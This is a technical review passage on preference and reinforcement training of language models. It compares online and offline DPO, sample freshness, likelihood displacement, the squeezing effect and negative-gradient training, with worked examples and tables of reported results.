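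### The 2024 experiments

The simplest test was a bandit problem, in which a policy picks an action, receives a reward and stops. The prompt was one token from a vocabulary of 100, and the response was ten tokens from the same vocabulary. The reward was the average of the ten tokens' scores and was known exactly. Tajwar and colleagues tried one reward function whose best responses were unlikely under the reference policy, and another whose best responses were close to what that policy already tended to produce. They trained with best-of-N. Small, frequent batches gave faster learning and higher reward with both functions, while large batches let the policy drift further from the version that had generated its data. But stale samples did much less harm when the reference policy already favoured good responses.

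The next tests used language models and replaced the exact reward with a reward model, which the trainer learned from preference pairs. Three artificial tasks rewarded responses for their length:

| Task | Preferred response | High-reward responses under the reference policy | Preference data | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | the shorter one | unlikely | similar to the reference policy's responses | faster learning, shorter responses |
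| Mode Length | the one closer to the average length | likely | similar to the reference policy's responses | almost none |
| Skew Length | the shorter one | unlikely | 95 per cent cut to much shorter lengths | faster learning, with wider gaps than in Min Length |

In Min Length, PPO raised the learned reward faster with a batch size of $B = 64$ or 128 than with 192 or 256. REINFORCE and online RWR followed the same pattern, apart from some unstable runs. In Mode Length, batch size hardly mattered, and the runs with the freshest samples were sometimes the unstable ones. No experiment tested the fourth combination, in which high-reward responses are already likely but the preference data are unlike the reference policy's output.

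The last test used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences, and the openly available model Pythia-1.4B. The reference policy generated two responses to each prompt, and a separate "gold" reward model chose between them. Fresher samples again led to higher gold reward for both RWR and REINFORCE. Tajwar and colleagues expected realistic preference data to behave like Min Length, because annotators tend to prefer responses much longer than a model usually generates. They report all these results as learning curves, which show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

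Repeated best-of-4 shows why the starting probability matters so much. Suppose, as before, that training reproduces the winners' distribution exactly in each round. A correct response with probability $p$ under the reference policy then has probability

$$1 - (1-p)^{4^k}$$

after $k$ rounds. If $p = 0.6$, a single round on the reference policy's samples gives 0.97, which leaves little for fresh samples to improve. If $p = 0.01$, one round gives only 0.04, but four rounds give 0.92. Those four rounds take 16 samples per prompt. To reach 0.92 in one round, the trainer would need the best of 256 samples from the reference policy.

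### The puzzle of the learned reward

In that example, a reliable check shows whether each new sample is right or wrong. In preference training, however, the reward model's only information about human preferences comes from the pairs that an offline method could use directly. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot add information about its source. Fitting a reward model to the pairs can therefore only lose information about what people prefer, and sampling new responses from the language model cannot restore it.

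Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, sharpened the puzzle with a proof that the two routes can end at the same policy. Suppose the reward model must have the form $r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$ for some policy $\pi$ that the language model can represent. Fitting it to the preference pairs picks out the policy $\hat\pi$ that explains them best, with reward $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$. An offline method would find $\hat\pi$ directly. RL on $\hat r$, with a bonus for variety in place of the KL penalty, has the optimum

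$$\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp \hat r(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp \hat r(x,y')} = \frac{\hat\pi(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} \hat\pi(y' \mid x)} = \hat\pi(y \mid x)$$

RL therefore finds the same policy as offline training would. The proof assumes that optimisation is perfect and that policies and reward models can express the same set of functions. Under one further assumption, the result also holds for DPO with a reference policy.

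In practice, online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise text, with GPT-4o as judge. Both versions started from the same checkpoint and preference pairs. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model learned from the original pairs, and formed new pairs from the best and the worst. The two runs took the same number of gradient steps, so extra training does not explain the gap. The gap stayed roughly constant when they trained on smaller fractions of the data.

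### The coverage argument

One explanation concerns coverage, meaning how well the preference pairs represent the responses the policy might produce. According to Swamy and colleagues, *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO and IPO need better coverage than online methods, because without it they cannot keep the policy close to the reference policy.

The running example shows how this can happen if we add a garbled response D, to which the reference policy gives a probability of one in a million, and the preference pairs contain only A, B and C. One policy, the optimum for $\beta = 0.25$, gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.05 and 0.86. Another gives D a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among A, B and C in the same proportions. The DPO loss depends only on the ratios between the probabilities of A, B and C, so it is the same for both policies, but their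 KL divergences from the reference policy are about 1.6 and 12.3.

A trainer that samples from the second policy would draw D nine times in ten. Each time, the KL penalty would be about $13.7\beta$, or 3.4 when $\beta = 0.25$, more than three times the reward for a correct answer. An offline trainer never draws D, and nothing in its loss discourages the drift. This also answers part of the puzzle, because although the data-processing inequality limits what a trainer can learn about human preferences, it can still learn from fresh samples which responses the policy has become likely to give.

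Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. They point out that adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO narrows the gap without closing it, and that SimPO, an offline method with no reference policy, performs well on several benchmarks. Online methods also do better on some tasks where staying close to the reference policy has little value. In their own experiments, both versions of DPO used the same regulariser.

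That last objection is weaker than it looks, because the DPO formula constrains only the responses in its dataset. The offline summarisation pairs came from a mixture of policies, whereas the online pairs came from the policy about to be trained. When Swamy and colleagues built a new offline dataset entirely from the supervised model's own samples, with GPT-4o choosing the winners, online DPO from that model did only about as well as offline DPO. They attribute this to the reward model relabelling the same kind of samples, but it also follows from the coverage argument. A further round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy, which had by then moved away from the model that generated the offline pairs.

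### An early test with shuffled data

An earlier experiment separated the effect of which responses a policy trains on from the effect of when it trains on them. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained T5 models, most with 770 million parameters, with the IPO loss on four preference datasets. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. The online runs reached a higher peak win rate than the offline runs on all four datasets, and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting policy.

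Tang and colleagues then saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and used them to train a new policy offline. The new policy trained on the same responses and labels, but not when it would have been likely to generate those responses. It did little better than ordinary offline training. A little shuffling did no harm, but performance fell once the order became random enough.

The shuffled data came much closer to the online result on pairs from Chat Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Shuffling also did little harm under supervised training on the better of two responses, a method that, unlike IPO, has no negative gradient. With larger policies, the gap between shuffled and online training narrowed on two of the three tasks where Tang and colleagues measured it.

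They took the main result as evidence against the coverage explanation, but by coverage they meant the diversity of responses in the data. The theoretical argument concerns drift, which a shuffled dataset cannot prevent. If the offline policy moves towards responses that the online run never produced, the dataset contains no examples that would correct it. Their other experiments also suggest that closeness to the current policy matters more than quality. Pairs from the final online policy, whose responses were much better, hardly helped offline training. Performance improved when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy.

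### Is judging easier to learn than generating?

Swamy and colleagues propose that the benefit of fresh samples comes from learning to judge before learning to generate. In a maze, for example, a modest number of examples can teach a network to judge whether a route reaches the goal without passing through walls, but a policy that produces routes must know which way to turn at every junction. If the rule for judging is simpler than the rule for generating, a network can learn to judge from fewer preference pairs. RL then only has to search among policies that are optimal for a simple reward, whereas an offline method searches among all policies.

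This is consistent with the equivalence proof, which compares the functions that the two networks can represent. Networks with the same capacity may still learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. Swamy and colleagues found two signs that judging summaries is easier than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected the best of $N$ summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one gave no clear gain. An ordinary reward model also predicted held-out preferences better than a policy whose log-probabilities served as the reward, although both started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same pairs. Tang and colleagues had also found that separate preference models were more accurate than policies of the same size.

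If the hypothesis is right, the online advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as generating. To test this, Swamy and colleagues first shortened the task to two-word summaries, which take almost no planning to generate. A round of online DPO improved on offline DPO by only about 1 percentage point. In a second test, they rewarded full summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a human-written reference summary in the same order. A judge would need to know the reference summary for every prompt, and could then write it out. Online DPO brought no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO still raised the score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

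The two-word test does not distinguish between the two explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed set of pairs covers them better, and the gap should also be small if coverage is the explanation. The ROUGE-L test is more informative. In both that test and the experiment where GPT-4o chose the winners, the offline pairs came from the policy's own samples, but the additional online round helped only with GPT-4o's preferences. So the kind of reward mattered even when the source of the pairs was similar.

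Easier judging cannot fully explain the benefit of fresh samples either. In the bandit experiment of Tajwar and colleagues, fresher samples helped even though the trainer knew the reward exactly and didn't have to learn to judge. In the shuffling experiment, the offline policy still fell short even though the preference model had labelled every pair. A simple reward explains why training a separate judge is useful, but not why the judge's labels become less useful as the samples age. That is better explained by the search over several rounds in the best-of-4 example and the control of drift in the coverage argument.

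### How fresh do the samples need to be?

Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline and online training on math problems, using a verifier, and on general instructions, using a reward model. The puzzle about information does not arise with a verifier, because each check of a new response adds correct information. For the instructions, they took 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and scored responses with an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model. The offline pairs came from the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As before, $s$ is the number of updates before the current weights are copied into the generating model again.

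| Training | NuminaMath, % correct | AlpacaEval, % wins | ArenaHard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

NuminaMath is a set of mathematical problems. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard test how well a model follows instructions. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates corrected for response length. A version of GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o judged ArenaHard. Standard errors were 0.4 to 0.6 points on NuminaMath and 1.0 to 1.5 on AlpacaEval. The 95 per cent confidence intervals on ArenaHard extended roughly 2 points either way.

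Offline DPO achieved 44 to 46 per cent of online DPO's gain on each of the three benchmarks. Starting with pairs from the model itself therefore helped, but not enough to match online DPO, because the policy's outputs soon diverged from those pairs. A lag of up to 100 updates did not measurably reduce performance on NuminaMath or Math500, which is consistent with the finding that light shuffling does no harm.

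For general instructions, the lag had to be smaller. Training with $s = 100$ was too unstable to use, at least with the settings chosen for that task, where 32 updates covered every prompt once. On ArenaHard, $s = 5$ matched fully online DPO, but $s = 10$ scored 7 points lower, well outside the confidence intervals. On AlpacaEval, $s = 10$ was almost as good as fully online training. "Semi-online" training can therefore match online training, but the acceptable lag depends on the task and perhaps on the benchmark.

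Choosing between online DPO and GRPO mattered less than choosing between online and offline training. Online DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval and GRPO on ArenaHard, and their difference on NuminaMath was within about two standard errors. The instruction results need some caution because the reward model gave higher scores to long answers, and responses grew longer during online training. Lanchantin and colleagues limited this effect by choosing checkpoints using a length-corrected reward. They tested only one starting model, which was already well trained.

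### When fresh samples are worse than static pairs

Whether fresh samples help depends heavily on the starting model. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared fresh pairs with static ones from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses by many models. Both datasets used the same prompts, and the same preference model labelled them. Each round of training drew its fresh pairs once, from the policy at the start of that round. The table gives each model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval before training, and the change after one round on each kind of pair. The last column shows how often the preference model chose the policy's own responses over the static ones.

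| Policy at the start of the round | Win rate before | Change with fresh pairs | Change with static pairs | Own responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | +9.5 | +3.1 | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B, supervised version | 8.1 | +5.6 | +12.7 | 40% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 5.8 | −1.6 | +0.2 | 23% |
| Zephyr-7B after a round on static pairs | 20.8 | +12.5 | +3.0 | 66% |
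| Zephyr-7B after a round on fresh pairs | 13.7 | +5.5 | +8.5 | 58% |

Training on fresh pairs improved Llama-3 about three times as much as training on static pairs, but improved Zephyr less than half as much. After one round on static pairs, Zephyr, like Llama-3, gained much more from fresh samples than from static ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that preference training has two stages. A weak policy first needs varied examples of what people prefer, and its own samples become more useful once it can produce good responses.

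Zephyr was also trained on pairs written by Llama-3, to separate the effects of variety and quality. These responses were better than the static ones but less varied. Training on them raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points when done first and by 8.6 points when done after a round on static pairs. More training on static pairs after that round raised it by only 3.0 points. This supports the claim that quality matters more in the later stage, although the test covers only one model.

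Sun and colleagues base a rule on the last column of the table. They recommend training on fresh pairs if the preference model usually prefers the policy's own responses, and on static pairs otherwise. The rule picks the better option in four of the five rows. It fails for Zephyr after a round of training on fresh pairs, where the policy's responses won 58 per cent of comparisons but static pairs still helped more. They attribute the failure to the lower quality of the fresh responses, which they had found in a separate comparison corrected for length. The Phi-2 results are weak evidence because the model's win rate never rose above 6.5 per cent under any DPO schedule. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B also did better with static pairs in every round, again with win rates below 10 per cent.

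These results seem to conflict with those of Tajwar and colleagues, who found fresh samples most useful when the reference policy rarely gave good responses. The benefit of fresh samples may depend on whether the policy can reach good responses in small steps. In Min Length, some samples are always a little shorter than others, so each round has shorter samples to reinforce. A weak chat model may produce only poor answers, and choosing the less poor of two teaches it little. Static pairs from stronger models contain responses the weak model would almost never write. In the terms of Zhao and colleagues, such a model needs support expansion before policy reshaping can help.

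### A psychological explanation

*Humanline* explains the advantage of online training through prospect theory, which describes how people judge uncertain outcomes. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of ordinary ones. For example, a 20 per cent chance of winning \$100 might feel like 30 per cent, while a 60 per cent chance of winning \$50 might feel like 50 per cent. *Humanline* treats a model's response as such an outcome and measures it by $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It argues that, to serve people well, training should use samples in the proportions that people perceive. Samples from the current policy come fairly close to those proportions, unlike samples from a much better or worse model. *Humanline* also derives the clipping in PPO and GRPO as a special case of sampling with this perceptual bias.

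If so, a trainer could imitate the effect with old data. The proposed method periodically resets the reference model to a recent version of the policy and clips each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, online versions of DPO, GRPO and the related method KTO had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of their offline versions. With resetting and clipping, training on the same offline data matched online training. Most of the improvement came from resetting the reference model, but closing the gap also required clipping.

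On mathematics, sampling 64 times less often made ordinary GRPO significantly worse, but the modified version matched fully online training. Both answered 59.3 per cent (± 1.9 points) of the MATH500 problems correctly. Resetting the reference model at every step made the reward collapse, but resetting it every 12 to 24 steps worked.

These results support the training method more than the psychological explanation. None of the experiments measured how people perceive the probability of a model's responses, and the theory's numerical form comes from studies of gambling. The mathematical task had an automatic reward and no human judge. A simpler explanation is that resetting the reference and clipping the ratios both limit how strongly old samples can influence the policy.

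The method also needs suitable data. *Humanline* ranked the offline responses by the average log-probability of their tokens under the starting model. Training on the lowest quarter, where typical token probabilities ranged from about 0.36 to 0.70, gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. The offline data that could replace fresh samples were therefore mostly responses that were already likely under the starting model, which is consistent with the coverage argument.

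## What happens when training pushes down disfavoured outputs?

In the three-response example, the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only C is correct. Suppose the policy samples A and the trainer applies an update with a coefficient of −1. The logits change by (−0.4, +0.3, +0.1), the reverse of a positive update on A. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. A loses about 0.16, and most of it (about 0.14) goes to B, which is also wrong, while C gains about 0.02.

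A negative gradient lowers an output's probability without targeting a better alternative, and here most of the freed probability goes to the likelier alternative. If the policy samples B next and the trainer pushes that down too, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.64, 0.24 and 0.13, so A regains everything it lost. A single positive update on C at the start would have raised its probability to 0.31, but the policy samples C only one time in ten. The other nine times, it samples an output that the trainer pushes down.

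### The offline comparisons of 2024

Tajwar and colleagues tested negative gradients in a fully offline setting, so fresh samples could not affect the result. They used a bandit problem with two reward functions to compare best-of-N, RWR, IPO, and a version of best-of-N with an extra loss term that lowers the probability of the dispreferred response. The extra term clearly improved best-of-N under both reward functions and closed the gap to IPO. Both methods with a negative gradient also moved further from the reference policy. The advantage was smaller when the reference policy already favoured good responses. In a simpler version of that case, with one-token responses, ordinary best-of-N beat IPO, possibly because there were few responses to choose from.

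The language-model tests followed the same pattern. DPO produced much shorter responses than Pref-FT or offline RWR in Min Length and Skew Length, where good responses were unlikely at the start, but all three performed about equally in Mode Length. On realistic preference data from AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, DPO raised the gold reward much more than Pref-FT did.

The best-of-N comparison gives the clearest evidence because the two methods differ by only one term, but it was run only on the toy problem. DPO differs from Pref-FT in more than the negative gradient, since it also uses a reference policy and coefficients that change during training.

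Tajwar and colleagues also tracked the log-probabilities of held-out responses. Pref-FT trained only on preferred responses but raised the log-probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred ones, so the gap between them hardly changed. DPO widened the gap. With Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, both responses became less likely. With the Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback, the preferred response became more likely and the dispreferred one less likely.

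They attribute the contrast to the data and the model's capacity. UltraFeedback often pairs responses from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so the responses differ more in meaning, and a larger model can separate them more easily. The experiment changed the model and the dataset together, so their separate effects can't be determined from it. In the bandit problem, IPO raised the probability of the preferred responses when there were few prompts. With more prompts, that probability fell and responses outside the dataset became more likely.

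### Why the preferred response can lose probability

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where training lowers the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

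A short calculation shows how it can happen. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. DPO gives them coefficients of equal size $c$ and opposite sign, so a small step changes the preferred response's log-probability by about

$$\eta\, c\, \big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

The first term is the gain from reinforcing the preferred response, and the second is the side effect of pushing down the disfavoured one. If the two gradients overlap enough, the side effect outweighs the gain and the preferred response becomes less likely, even though the gap between the two responses still widens.

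Displacement requires shared parameters, so it cannot happen when each response has a separate logit, as in the earlier DPO step on "C over A". Suppose a model answers No, Never or Yes with probabilities 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and training can adjust only one shared number, roughly how affirmative the answer is. Raising this number by one unit changes the logits of No, Never and Yes by −2, −3 and +2. The loss requires No to gain on Never, so training has to raise the number. A step of half a unit changes the probabilities to 0.66, 0.05 and 0.29. No is now more likely relative to Never, but both have lost probability to Yes.

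Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. Each prompt stated an opinion and asked whether the model agreed, and each answer was one word. They first gave each model supervised training on the preferred words, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
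|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and No with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, and other spellings of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and other spellings of Sure |

Earlier work attributed the effect to limited model capacity, the number of training examples or the length of responses. None of these can be necessary, because the effect also occurred with one prompt and one-word answers. The shift in the third row is harmless because probability moved between spellings of the same answer. When the preferred and dispreferred words were close in meaning, probability often moved to words with the opposite meaning.

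For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. It uses hidden embeddings, the vectors that a network computes from the text so far before converting them into logits. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of these vectors over all positions in the preferred and dispreferred responses. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

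The score has the same form as the change in log-probability above, with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts a fall in the preferred response's probability. To test this, the researchers trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from different parts of the ranking. Preferred responses gained probability on the lowest-scoring pairs and lost more probability as the score rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the effect. These runs held the model and data source fixed, so they are more direct evidence that similarity causes the fall than the comparison between Pythia and Mistral.

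### The effect on refusals

Displacement matters most when the lost probability can shift to a harmful response. Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses per prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as preferred. Both models already refused most requests, so for more than 70 per cent of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. Much of DPO's training therefore pushed down refusals that closely resembled the ones it pushed up.

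After training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, and Llama's fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Refusals fell similarly on test prompts. A trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop, because the models were trained only to refuse. Responses from another model cannot explain it either, because each model wrote its own pairs.

Two remedies prevented the fall. One adds a supervised term to the DPO loss that directly raises the preferred response's log-probability. The other removes pairs whose responses are too similar. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, and this raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Filtering therefore discards much of the dataset when most pairs are near-identical.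 Using a more varied set of responses, generated by other models and labelled by people, avoided the problem without filtering.

### Pushing down a response that is already unlikely

A dispreferred response can also cause trouble if it is very different from what the model would write. For example, the reference policy gives the garbled response D a probability of one in a million. Pushing D down changes the logits of A, B, C and D by about (+0.6, +0.3, +0.1, −1). D has almost no probability to lose, but the other logits rise by different amounts, so the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07. Five such updates raise A to 0.97 and reduce C, the correct response, to 0.004, even though the training pushed down only D.

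YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, give a formula for where the probability goes. They state it for tokens, but it applies equally to the responses here. If the trainer pushes down $s$ with a coefficient of −1, any other response $i$ changes by about

$$\Delta p_i \approx \eta\, p_i \Big(p_s + p_i - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

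The sum is 0.46 in the running example. Pushing down A, with $p_s = 0.6$, raises both of the others. Pushing down D, with $p_s$ near zero, raises only A, because A is the only response whose probability is above 0.46.

Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, because a push on an unlikely response squeezes probability out of almost everything else and into the most likely response. Their analysis, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates it, describes how an update on a prompt $x$ changes the log-probabilities for another prompt $x'$:

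$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x', x)\, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

The last factor, $\mathcal{G}$, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, so it gives the direction and strength of the push. The middle factor, $\mathcal{K}$, measures how strongly an update on $x$ also moves the logits at $x'$. The first, $\mathcal{A}$, converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. A large negative push from training on one prompt can therefore disturb responses to prompts not used in training, if the network treats them similarly to the trained prompt.

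DPO also has a positive term, which limits the damage. With separate logits, a step on "C over D" raises C and lowers D without changing the logits of A or B. In a real model, however, the two responses soon diverge. The negative term then acts on next-token probabilities in contexts that never occur in the preferred response, where the positive term cannot cancel its effect.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, attributes the squeezing effect to "easy negatives". These are dispreferred responses that the model already separates well from the preferred ones. The loss on such pairs is small, but DPO often does not reduce their gradient enough. Even a dispreferred response that was very unlikely from the start receives DPO's full initial push of $\beta/2$.

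Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to train on both the preferred and dispreferred responses before pushing the dispreferred one down. Raising the probability of an unlikely response first means that the later push takes probability mainly from that response instead of from its neighbours. Sampling from the current policy has a similar effect, because the policy would produce D only about once in a million responses, whereas an offline dataset can present it on every pass.

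Displacement is worst when the responses are too similar, while squeezing is worst when the dispreferred response is already very unlikely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) finds both of these nearly opposite conditions in one theorem about GRPO. According to the theorem, correct responses gain less probability, or lose it, when wrong responses are unlikely or have similar hidden embeddings to the correct ones.

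### Training on failures alone

The policy's own failures are usually fairly likely outputs, so they should make safer negatives. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can learn from its failures alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, sampling eight responses to each. In one run they trained only on correct responses, with a reward of +1, and in another only on wrong responses, with a reward of −1.

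They measured the results with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the estimate for one problem is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$, and the overall score is the average over all problems. They drew 256 responses per problem. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is the fraction of problems the model solves at least once in 256 attempts.

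| Training | MATH, k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 17.9 | 46.7 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 24.1 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 22.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 24.0 | 50.0 |
| Weighted REINFORCE | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 24.7 | 56.7 |

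Training on failures raised accuracy on MATH almost as much as PPO did, without reinforcing any correct answer, and did not lower pass@256. Training on successes also raised accuracy, but it lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. The AIME differences at $k = 256$ deserve less weight because AIME has only 30 problems, so each counts for 3.3 points. With Qwen3-4B, training on failures reached 94.0 per cent on MATH, about the same as GRPO, while training on successes brought no improvement.

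On perfectly fresh samples, the two kinds of training have the same average update. The total probability of wrong responses is one minus that of correct responses, so lowering the first is the same as raising the second. In the running example, pushing down A and B whenever the policy produces them changes the logits on average by

$$0.6 \times (-0.4, +0.3, +0.1) + 0.3 \times (+0.6, -0.7, +0.1) = (-0.06, -0.03, +0.09)$$

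which is exactly the average REINFORCE update. The different results must therefore come from the randomness of individual updates, or from departures from this ideal. Zhu and colleagues made several updates on each round of samples, clipped the probability ratios and divided by response length.

Random sampling alone can explain a loss of variety. Suppose two correct responses, C1 and C2, each have probability 0.05. If the policy happens to produce C1 first, a positive update with a step size of 1 makes C1 2.7 times as likely as C2. The policy will then produce C1 more often, and training will reinforce it again. Pushing down A or B instead leaves C1 and C2 equally likely. Zhu and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability, fell rapidly when they trained on successes but stayed close to its original level when they trained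 on failures.

Their explanation is that lowering a wrong token's probability raises the probabilities of the alternatives in proportion to their current values, so training keeps the model's existing ranking of them. This helps only if the model already ranks good alternatives highly. In the running example, the ranking favours B. They tested two models, both from the Qwen family, which is strong in mathematics, and they note this limitation.

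Performance declined after hundreds of updates on wrong responses alone. It did not decline with Weighted REINFORCE, which gives correct responses a reward of 0.1 and wrong ones −1. YSS and colleagues likewise found that SmolLM3-3B learned quickly under negative-only training but later collapsed.

Training only on successes sometimes works at least as well as training on failures too. YSS and colleagues kept GRPO's clipping and group baseline but trained only on responses with above-average rewards. Their method matched or outperformed GRPO with three model families on mathematics and question answering. With right-or-wrong rewards, their baseline multiplies the update on each prompt by one minus the model's success rate on that prompt, so training puts less weight on problems the model already solves. Zhu and colleagues' positive-only version doesn't include this factor.

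### Correct answers that barely gain

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for displacement in GRPO. For each question, they sampled eight responses, made one GRPO update, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct responses changed. They then restored the original weights before moving to the next question. For comparison, they repeated the measurement with the negative terms removed from the update.

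After one GRPO update to three small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, correct responses to some questions barely gained probability or even lost it, which Deng and colleagues call lazy likelihood displacement. Without the negative terms, many of the same responses gained several times as much probability. But after full training, Qwen-Math-1.5B's average score was 1.3 per cent lower without the negative terms than with ordinary GRPO.

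Wrong responses to the affected questions tended to be nearly right. Some made a mistake only near the end, and others reached the correct answer but wrote it in the wrong format. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it makes the correct steps less likely along with the mistake. It also divides by the standard deviation, which makes this worse on easy questions. If seven of eight responses are correct, the single failure has an advantage of about −2.65, while each success has only +0.38.

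Removing all near-misses would discard useful data. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reports Hamdan and Yuret's finding that near-miss negatives provide a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers. The paper also proposes training a separate model to write plausible but wrong solutions as negatives. The steps that a near-miss shares with a correct response can cause displacement, while its mistake provides the useful information.

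Deng and colleagues' remedy follows this logic by reducing the penalty on tokens in wrong responses where it would most lower the probability of correct ones. It identifies these tokens, which often coincide with key reasoning steps, by using the correct responses in the group for comparison. The method outperformed GRPO in mathematics on models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also proposes a score for identifying harmful tokens before the update.

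### How much weight should failures get?

The right balance between successes and failures may change during training. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe each method by the total weight it gives to successes and to failures. For GRPO without division by the standard deviation, both weights are $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate on the prompt. They kept the weight on successes fixed and divided the weight on failures by $\delta$, so $\delta = 0.5$ doubles that weight.

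They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 competitive programming problems. Values of $\delta$ above 1, which favour successes, made entropy collapse. Values below 1 kept entropy high and brought rapid early gains, but the reward later declined, pass@100 fell, and GRPO caught up. Zhu and colleagues' success in training on failures alone may therefore be limited to the early phase of training, as the decline in their longer runs also suggests.

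Decugis and colleagues traced the later decline to how the weights changed. Under failure-heavy training, most of the change was in the output layer, which converts hidden embeddings into logits, and 78 to 96 per cent of that layer's change followed a single direction, compared with just over 60 per cent under balanced training. Failed programs vary more than correct ones, so when a batch contains many failures, their separate effects on the weights largely cancel. Only the effect they share remains, which here was mainly a push against tokens that are not code. The model can improve quickly by moving in that direction, but it learns little else.

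On fresh samples, changing $\delta$ changes the size of the average update for a prompt but not its direction. It multiplies the gradient of the success rate by $1 - p + p/\delta$. With $\delta = 0.5$, this factor is 1.1 for a prompt that the model solves 10 per cent of the time and 1.9 for one that it solves 90 per cent of the time. Heavier punishment of failures therefore also shifts training towards easy prompts, which may explain some of the measured effect.

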